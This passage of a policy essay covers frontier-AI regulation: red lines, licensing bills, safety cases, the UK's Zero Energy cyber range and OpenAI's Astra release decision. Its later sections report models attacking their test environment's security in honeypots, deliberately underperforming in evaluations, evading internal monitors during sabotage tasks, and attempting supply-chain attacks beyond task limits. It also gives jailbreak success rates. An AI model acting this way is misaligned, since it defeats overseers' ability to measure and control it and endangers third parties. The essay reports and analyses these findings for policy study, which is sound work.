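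Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, which is progress that developers have made but are not yet using. While the limit held, companies would keep finding better training methods, which thieves could steal. If somebody then relaxed or broke the limit, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without it. They propose limiting research on pretraining methods as well, which is similar to the draft treaty's answer for compute.

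Even so, they support the proposal. They think an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and they expect auditors who can read a company's training code and data to catch blatant cheating. They add that perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, because it is a definite number. This seems right, but once auditors have to decide whether a company has worsened its score on purpose, the rule depends on expert judgement, which a bright line is supposed to avoid.

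Kaplan would add three measures to loss: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures on the share of research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. Together, such measures would reflect the danger much better than perplexity does, but they would be harder to turn into a ban, because someone would have to decide what to do when one looked bad and the others looked fine.

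### What experts and AI researchers think of red lines

The experts in the 2024 survey supported the general idea of red lines. Their mean agreement was 1.01 that unacceptable capabilities should define some thresholds, and 1.27 that a company should pause development and deployment after crossing one. The statement with the most support of all 98, at 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. But the experts also wanted thresholds to keep changing, giving a score of 1.47 to "future-proof" thresholds, by which Schuett and colleagues meant thresholds that are updated frequently.

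The survey may overstate support for red lines. It didn't ask whether thresholds were a suitable way to govern AI, and the paper acknowledges that the questions may have implied that they were. Respondents could also easily agree that there should be red lines because they didn't have to choose a number.

Field and colleagues heard more doubts when they asked AI researchers to explain their views. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews were about AI that automates AI research, which 20 of the 25 considered one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees were split over whether red lines were a good response, but almost all favoured more transparency.

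The doubters' first objection was about wording. A forecaster at a nonprofit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, a coding test score is easy to measure, but the danger is "autonomous self-improvement", which is hard to measure. The second objection was about enforcement, which a researcher at a leading AI company expected to be "a nightmare". Even ordinary programming tools can make an AI system run better, so investigators might struggle to tell when a system had improved itself. Some participants feared that effective enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance.

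The third objection was about timing. One former company researcher said a red line set too early could block beneficial work, and one set too late would be useless. Another participant expected any threshold chosen now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often without being asked. But a government that learns of a danger through transparency still needs a rule or a power to stop it.

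One former company researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which also fits the 14-day limit fairly well. The limit applies however valuable an experiment is, so it sometimes stops good research, but no applicant can win an exception by argument or persistence. A clever supervisor would make better decisions about most AI models, but a fixed limit would be more reliable if companies were putting great pressure on the supervisor, or if an AI system were good at persuading people.

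These interviews are better evidence of how the researchers reason than of how common each view is in the field as a whole. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and they used an AI model, Claude, to help sort the transcripts by position. They also told participants that a red line is a limit that "should trigger a big response", which could mean an emergency meeting rather than a ban, so some who supported red lines may have had something much weaker than a prohibition in mind.

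### The nearest equivalent to 14 days

The 14-day rule uses a count of days, which anybody can check, as a proxy for the appearance of the primitive streak, a marker that people care about. The proxy works because human embryos all develop on roughly the same schedule.

A fixed limit on AI could be based on capabilities, training compute or perplexity. Capabilities are the most direct basis, because people want to prevent serious help with biological weapons, not a large number of operations. Training compute is an indirect measure, but a developer can calculate it in advance and an inspector can check it without judging how intelligent the model is. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, tracks ability more closely than compute does, but a developer can learn it only by training the model, and can distort it.

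Unlike embryos, AI does not develop on a fixed schedule. If embryos reached the primitive streak a little earlier every year, a 14-day limit would eventually permit most of what it was written to prevent. A limit based on training compute has this problem, as Anthropic's disclosure showed.

A closer copy of the 14-day rule would use both parts. It could prohibit training beyond a certain number of operations or once tests showed a named dangerous ability, whichever came first. The tests would stop some dangerous models below the limit on operations, and the limit would stop large models whose dangerous abilities the testers had missed. A model that stayed below the limit and also did badly in tests, by accident or on purpose, would still be allowed.

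The compute limit would also have to fall as training methods improved. A law on AI could follow the pattern of the 1990 Act, letting a regulator lower the limit quickly but leaving any increase to the legislature. Each reduction would forbid more harmless models, though, and companies that had bought chips for a lawful project could find it banned before they finished. They would have much less of the certainty that made the 14-day limit useful to scientists.

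## How licences for AI models would work

Lawmakers who set a fixed limit on AI have to choose a number before they know which models it will stop. A licensing authority could instead judge each model or training plan when a developer submits it. No American AI company needs such a licence today, but companies' own safety frameworks, restricted access to dangerous abilities and voluntary government reviews already provide some of the same checks. Proposals now before Congress would add legal force, but they differ over which step needs permission and who bears the burden of proof.

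### Permissions that companies grant themselves

A company's safety framework works roughly like a licensing system inside one firm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has two thresholds for each kind of danger. A model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm is "High" and needs safeguards before release. One that could open up new routes is "Critical" and needs safeguards during development too. Work may continue past either threshold once the company judges the safeguards good enough, so neither is a bright line. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

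Anthropic applied its own framework when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The framework required stronger safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out, so it released the model with stronger filters and tighter security. A cautious regulator would also act on such doubt. But Anthropic itself judged whether the safeguards were adequate, and it would have lost revenue if it had decided they weren't. It is as if the Newcastle clinic had set its own conditions for mitochondrial donation and approved its own patients. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, and some have loosened them.

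State legislators have tried to make these frameworks public without turning them into licences. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes bills in California, New York and Michigan that required large developers to publish how they assess and reduce risk and secure their models. California's bill, SB 53, has since become law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks, a few years after OpenAI called for licensing. Publication lets outsiders hold a company to its own standard, but the company still sets that standard.

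Restricted access is closer to a true licence, although the company issues it and the customer holds it. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2.

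Vetting applicants can reduce both false passes and false refusals. If everyone had the same version, Anthropic would have to either deny useful answers to a vaccine laboratory or give the same answers to a would-be poisoner. But vetting doesn't limit what Anthropic itself does with the model, or what someone could do with a stolen copy. Anthropic also earns money from the applicants it accepts, and a laboratory it turns away has no public authority to appeal to.

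### What the US government does now

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a lawyer who studies AI policy, dates a sharp change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its first Mythos model and its unprecedented cyber abilities. He writes that the Trump administration had spent the previous months dismissing national security concerns about AI, and had engaged with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

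The administration then began reviewing new frontier models under an executive order of June 2026, but the reviews are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) reports that in October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

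Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, argues that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). This may fairly describe how companies now behave, because a developer that submits a model, waits for officials and makes the changes they ask for has gone through something very like approval.

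Congress has passed no licensing law for AI, so reviews are voluntary. A company that skipped one might lose government contracts or political goodwill, but officials would need some other legal power to stop the release. A voluntary system also works least well for the models that most need review, because a company that expects its model to fail has the strongest reason not to take part.

### The proposals for a federal law

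In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that it would do net harm because it overrode so many state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the pair introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks later.

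Trahan published a revised version in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version lets states pass stricter laws and adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

Two stronger bills appeared in December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. SAFE is the only one of the three bills with formal backing from both parties, because Maloy is a Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

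Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico obtained and published in October. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training, but not a general pause.

| Arrangement | Who may refuse | On what ground | Who has to make the case |
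|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company's leaders | Safeguards fall short of the company's own standard | The company's staff |
| MONITOR Act | The federal regulator | The model has not earned approval | The developer |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary | The model fails federal safety standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | The developer on the standards, the government for an emergency halt |
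| Revised FRONTIER Act | The federal government | The model is dangerous | The government |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk of major harm | The government |
| Amodei's plan | The federal government | The training is too risky | The government |

Who bears the burden of proof depends largely on what happens if nobody makes a decision. Under MONITOR, the model stays unreleased, so the developer has to persuade the regulator. Where the government only has the power to block a release, the developer can release the model unless officials act.

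Both systems should reach the same answer when there is strong evidence of danger or safety. They differ when the evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new model. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. A regulator that had to approve each release could withhold permission because of that doubt, but a government lawyer who had to prove danger to a judge would have very little evidence. Similarly, the HFEA panel's early finding that the evidence "does not suggest" mitochondrial donation is unsafe would probably have defeated an attempt to block the treatment, but it was not enough for the HFEA to approve it.

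A deadline can shift the burden even if the standard stays the same. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, criticises a proposal to require that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, test models before release. Under that plan CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The paper points out that the requirement would therefore bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. A legislature could reverse the effect by treating silence as a refusal, but shortages of government staff would then delay companies' releases.

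### From application to decision

A licensing law must first specify which activity needs permission. MONITOR requires approval before release. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally or made it available to others. The original bill's official title, as given in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, refers to oversight of both "development and deployment". Amodei's plan would also cover training.

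The law must also specify who has to apply for a licence. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft uses a threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute and a revenue test of $500 million. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the lower threshold would probably cover more frontier models. But if a company has to meet both tests, a start-up could train a dangerous model and stay outside the law until it had enough revenue. The original FRONTIER Act instead sorted developers into tiers with different duties.

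A business might change a licensed model that it didn't train, for example by giving it access to laboratory robots or retraining it on virology papers. The HFEA would require new permission for a comparable change to a research project, which is why Niakan had to apply before adding gene editing to an existing licence. An AI authority could do the same for major changes and, like the HFEA, require each applicant to name a person responsible for compliance. Ordinary software updates would need an exemption, or the authority would receive more applications than it could handle.

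The evidence would probably arrive as a safety case. For a model that answers virology questions well, the authority might ask for three pieces of work:

- a trial comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine, on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task
- attempts by skilled outsiders to get round the filters
- an inspection of the security that protects the model from thieves

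Publishing such a list in advance would help developers plan and make it easier for outsiders to notice if the authority later lowered its standard. The HFEA's panel did this for mitochondrial donation in 2011, although it changed the list as the science developed.

The proposals disagree most about who should do the testing. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies, while MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations. Schiff had argued in September for "truly independent monitors" within AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom backs FRONTIER, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that any attempt to write perfect, permanent rules would fail, and that a competitive market of verifiers would adapt better. Government staff are less dependent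 on the company's money, and if they work on site they can see models that the public never will. But CAISI would have to compete for these staff with the companies they were checking.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they evaluate could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but evaluators could still have a reason to write one if they hope to be hired again.

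The draft also sets a very demanding test for blocking a model. The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it.

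In Anthropic's draft bill, the word "imminent" matters more than the number of casualties. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 1% chance of helping someone start a pandemic in the next three years, and the pandemic would kill a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, 200 times the draft's threshold, but a judge might well decide that a 1% risk spread over three years isn't imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic's spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies", and a demanding test protects companies from officials who act on a hunch. However, Rijo reports that a court could halt a model for 45 days. A halt that short would do a company limited damage, which is a reason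 to accept weaker evidence for it.

SAFE gives the decision to the Commerce Secretary, who could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary can act faster than a court and consider risks that aren't imminent. But the Secretary also sits in the president's cabinet and has a duty to promote American business. The HFEA's Licence Committee had less reason to favour an applicant or a minister. A Commerce Secretary who had to publish the evaluators' advice and explain any departure from it would find it harder to decide on political grounds.

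### Conditions and withdrawal

A licence can also control what happens after approval. An AI authority could limit a model to vetted users, require the developer to monitor for misuse, or forbid particular tools until there is more evidence. SAFE would go well beyond conditions on a single model by letting CAISI require companies to set, and then "adhere to", bounds on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources that go into new models. CAISI could also make them maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

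Such a ban would bind companies, but it wouldn't be a bright-line prohibition, because CAISI could relax it without going back to Congress. This would help if CAISI set the first limits badly, but it would also give companies a reason to lobby CAISI constantly for looser limits. Lobbying the HFEA to relax the 14-day limit is pointless, because only Parliament can change it.

Withdrawing a licence has little effect unless somebody can turn the model off. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). That requirement is realistic for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. An AI authority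 could then end every use of a bad model within hours. In this respect it would be better placed than the HFEA, which cannot reverse the effects of a badly chosen treatment on a child born from it.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, which are the internal numbers that make a model work. Anyone can then copy and run the model, so no authority could recall it. A licence to publish weights would therefore be practically permanent, and the authority should demand much stronger evidence before granting one than it would for a model it could suspend.

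SAFE would also fine companies that break its rules and let the government stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months, until June 2028 even if Congress had passed the draft on the day it appeared. In the meantime, the government could stop a model it knew to be dangerous but would lack most of the new tests that might identify one.

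### Training can create the hazard

The HFEA could license Niakan's gene editing on modest evidence because the law kept research separate from treatment. Study and use are harder to separate in AI. A developer normally has to train a new frontier model to find out what it can do, so the model already exists by the time its capabilities are known.

A trained model can do harm before it is released, and approval at the point of release, as in MONITOR, would come too late to prevent that. A thief could copy the model. The developer's staff could give it access to important systems when they use it to write code or run experiments. It might also act in ways that nobody intended. Jacobs, making the case for SAFE, complained that companies' models "break out of test environments" and hack other companies.

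The obvious remedy is to license training as well, but an authority would then have to decide before the model existed, when it had the least evidence. It could look at smaller models built with the same methods, the developer's forecast of the full-sized model's abilities, and the developer's security. This evidence would be indirect, like the stem cells that the HFEA's panel used to predict what would happen in embryos, and the full-sized model could have a new ability that the smaller ones lacked.

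The authority could license a training run in stages. It could permit the first tenth of the run, have evaluators test the partly trained model, and then decide whether to permit the rest. If a dangerous ability appeared early, the developer would have to stop or add safeguards. Each pause would leave expensive chips idle, so the authority would need to reserve staged licences for runs that might produce a large jump in ability.

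Isolation could restore some of the separation found in embryo law. A developer could train and test a model on computers with no outside connection and let nobody use it for real work until the authority was satisfied. This would protect outsiders reasonably well while the isolation lasted. But the developer would be under great pressure to end it, because one of the most valuable uses of a strong new model is to help build the next one. Amodei's plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. The wait would give evaluators some time with the model, but its length doesn't depend on what they find.

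### Objections to approval regulation

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell examined the idea of copying that agency. They define approval regulation as a system in which the government requires a minimum of experiments and bases a licence at least partly on the results. They argue that a simple application of this system to frontier AI would be a poor fit, for four reasons.

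It is hard to define the product being licensed, because a model's abilities change with further training or new tools, whereas a pill has a fixed composition. This problem looks manageable, since a licence can cover a model together with its tools and safeguards, as the HFEA licenses a technique, a clinic and sometimes a patient.

A more serious problem is that nobody has a full list of the ways AI could do harm, or the odds of each, whereas researchers can count side effects in a drug trial. Researchers also can't run trials of a real catastrophe, and even for a known type of failure that they can test, it takes many trials to show that the failure is rare. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), so it would take about three million trials without a failure to support a claim that the rate is less than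 one in a million.

An approval requirement can give companies a reason to produce evidence that wouldn't otherwise exist. Scientists who wanted to offer mitochondrial donation had to do the experiments an expert panel had asked for, and those experiments revealed reversion before the first British patient had treatment. This worked partly because the panel knew what kind of failure to look for, and AI regulators often won't.

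Carpenter and Ezell also point out that AI risks can spread, and that developers, cloud companies and businesses share responsibility for a model. A dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, and they can weigh the risk for themselves. A cyberattack harms people who never used the model, so a trial that studied only users would miss it. That makes testing harder, but it strengthens the case for requiring approval, because the victims have no say in the company's decision. Shared responsibility is a better argument against licensing only the developer. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation. They think regulators could learn from lighter rules first and that better tests could overcome some of the difficulties.

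Delay is a more practical objection. Mitochondrial donation took almost six years to get from its first scientific review to the HFEA's approval, and an AI model would be obsolete long before that. Refusing a licence also does harm, since a model that finds software flaws can help the people who repair them. Restricted access would partly solve these problems, because an authority could let vetted hospitals and security teams use a model during the review and decide later about everybody else.

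Liability would avoid the wait altogether. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft under negotiation in the Senate in September combined a power to block models with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. SAFE would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Large potential damages should make a company more careful, but only up to the amount it can pay. A developer worth $10 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $2 trillion disaster than a $20 billion disaster, so liability works best alongside a licence for the extreme cases.

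Critics of licensing also worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. AI evaluators would depend on companies for access, often for jobs, and under some plans for fees. Good experimental evidence shows that the method of payment matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories went on to pollute less.

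An AI model is much harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, so the effect might be smaller. The experiment still suggests a cheap way to improve any plan that relies on private evaluators, including Anthropic's draft and the Super Intelligence Force's auditors. Companies would pay into a fund, and the government would choose which evaluator inspects each company. This wouldn't protect companies from a government that used licences to punish those it disliked. For that protection, a company needs written reasons for a refusal and a right to challenge them in court.

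The remaining objection is that licensing favours large firms, which may be why some of them have asked for it. Much of the cost of applying doesn't depend on a firm's size. If a review cost $5 million, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it, while a small start-up might not survive. Anthropic's draft bill doesn't include licences, which slightly weakens the suspicion that large firms want them as a barrier to competitors. Congress could also use a revenue test to exempt small companies, but a firm with hardly any income could still gain a dangerous capability through a cheap training method or a stolen model. It would be safer to decide who must apply by what their model might be able to do, and to use public money to test models from firms that can't afford it.

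## Whether tests can show that a model is safe enough

A licence for an AI model is worth no more than the evidence behind it. Most of that evidence would come from evaluations, which can support three different claims:

- the model lacks a dangerous ability
- its safeguards stop people from misusing the abilities it has
- the model will behave well, keeping to its instructions and permissions even when nobody is trying to misuse it

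Safety testing covers several different claims, and a good result on one is weak evidence for the others. A model that refuses every request to write a cyberattack may still be able to write one, and a thief who copied the model could train it to stop refusing.

### What each claim needs

To find out what a model can do, evaluators try to get its best performance. They switch off its safeguards so that refusals don't hide its abilities, give it suitable tools and let it work for a long time. One success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that it needed more time or another attempt.

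A model that fails a task ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Even if the rate were 1%, an attacker who ran the model 300 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ability tests are more reassuring when a model falls far short, such as when it can't finish the opening steps of an attack even with an expert's help. Frontier models now fall short by much less in biology and cybersecurity, which is why their developers often report that they can't rule an ability out.

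A developer that claims its safeguards work needs testers who act like determined attackers. They write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and change tactics when one fails. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, somebody who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, so the true figure could be much lower. Testers therefore need to make repeated attempts against all the safeguards together.

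Good behaviour is the hardest of the three to establish, since it covers everything a model might do in millions of tasks. Evaluators can set up a honeypot, a test that offers the model a tempting chance to break the rules. They can also run the model on a large sample of ordinary work and count how often it breaks the rules. Both methods are reliable only if the model acts in tests as it would elsewhere.

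All three claims are about something bad not happening, so the evidence for them is only as good as the search for the bad thing.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case has to connect results of these different kinds to a decision. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at finding software flaws. Its safety case might run like this:

- With its safeguards off, the model broke into weakly defended test networks but failed 200 attempts on a hardened one, meaning one with strong security.
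- Outside testers attacked the safeguards for six weeks and found four ways round them. The developer closed all four, and the testers could not reopen them.
- In 50,000 realistic tasks, the model never used access that it hadn't been given, and a monitoring system can halt it if it does.
- Public release would therefore add little to the risk of a serious attack, as long as the developer repeats the tests whenever it changes the model.

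A reviewer would look for gaps between the tests and the conclusion, and for weaknesses that several parts of the argument share. For example, the outside testers might have attacked a version that could only chat, while customers will get one that can run programs. Shared weaknesses matter when safeguards are combined. If filters block 99% of harmful requests and the monitor catches 90%, one harmful request in a thousand gets through, but only if the two fail independently. A request that gets past the filters may well get past the monitor too, in which case the figure is closer to one in a hundred.

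Setting out the argument this way also shows what would overturn it. If a new version of the model broke into the hardened network, the developer could no longer argue that the model lacked the ability, and would have to base the case for release entirely on safeguards and the model's behaviour. OpenAI was in that position with its Astra models.

### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges for models to attack. On 1 December 2026 it published results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. In AISI's earlier ranges, the designers left a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026),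 no deliberately planted route. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and gave them no human help. The figures come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
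|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI reported that both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less informative because, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

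A significant setup error gave the models more initial access to the company's internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords or other login details, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who has already gained some access to the network. The results are therefore strong evidence that the Astra models can move through a hardened network once inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

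Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks, and it had no security staff watching for intruders. The lack of defenders may have helped the models a good deal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model succeeded at every individual network attack simulation task but at only 52% of evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that found a way through a live network might therefore still set off an alarm.

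This casts little doubt on how quickly models have improved. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. By November, OpenAI's Astra models were completing a much harder simulated network in every attempt. The median cost of a successful attack was 60% lower for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched about eleven weeks earlier.

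A test can also become too easy. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Now that models succeed every time, the range can show whether the next one is faster or cheaper but not how much more it could do. Thesis9 reports that AISI wants people to read the results as "a floor" for what models can do.

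### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

OpenAI had reached its own conclusion about the ability three months earlier. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working attacks that exploit them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry out the attack from start to finish.

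On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. That doubt was enough to trigger the stronger safeguards the framework requires for a Critical model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored what it did in training and testing.

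OpenAI had a recent reason to take the danger seriously, because AI agents taking one of its cyber tests had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks to make its systems more secure, and held back a large training run for a future version of Astra until 28 August.

By 1 September OpenAI was convinced that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that it had seen some of the answers in training. The company therefore wrote a new test using 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that too. Outside experts and staff can disagree about such an ability even after careful work. In assessments that OpenAI described as expert-led, Astra found and exploited unknown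 flaws in a hardened browser and operating system, whereas Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two may have used different targets or tools. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular's result alone, it might well have given Astra a lower rating.

AISI says the Zero Energy results support the Critical rating, particularly the condition on attacking a hardened target from start to finish. The setup error slightly weakens that support, because it left part of the work already done for the models. But the rating never depended on Zero Energy, and a model needs to meet only one of the conditions to be rated Critical.

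Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra had the dangerous ability, it needed evidence about the other two claims. It said its safeguards had to cover both people misusing the model and the model taking harmful, unauthorised actions. It cited four measures against misuse: the improved refusals, filters for harmful requests, stricter treatment of accounts that seemed risky, and a decision to limit advanced cyber work at first to a small group of testers.

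The most striking evidence of good behaviour came from a honeypot based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave each model very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, added a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

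OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model two days later. This was 27 days after it first announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Under its framework, the decision was OpenAI's own, and neither September document identifies who made it or how much remaining risk they were willing to accept.

The *Safety overview* acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise broke fewer rules than GPT-5.6 Sol.

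Deliberate underperformance can't produce a successful attack, so the Critical rating stands. The evidence that Astra behaves well is less secure. If the flags in the coding simulation depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, a fall in flags could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that its misbehaviour was harder to see. The honeypot result is less affected because an attack on a test system leaves traces, but it covers only one kind of temptation.

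Other testers have also reported worse behaviour. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent tests in which Astra went beyond the limits of its task. Gooding was writing for Socket, a security company with some interest in publicising such attacks. Still, if a model never misbehaves in its developer's tests but does in someone else's, there is not yet enough evidence to claim that it behaves well in general.

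OpenAI accepted delays, and its documents contain most of the elements of a safety case, but it did not publish an argument that connects them. The documents show that Astra refuses most jailbreaks and that its monitors sometimes miss things, but not how OpenAI used these findings to justify the word "sufficiently". A licensing authority could have asked how often the model and its monitors fail on the same request, and could have delayed the general release until it had an answer.

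OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's safety documentation on 17 November, again with a Critical rating. According to Thesis9, OpenAI added tighter safeguards at launch and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users. Zero Energy can't show whether those safeguards work, because AISI had switched them off.

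### Why testing is getting harder

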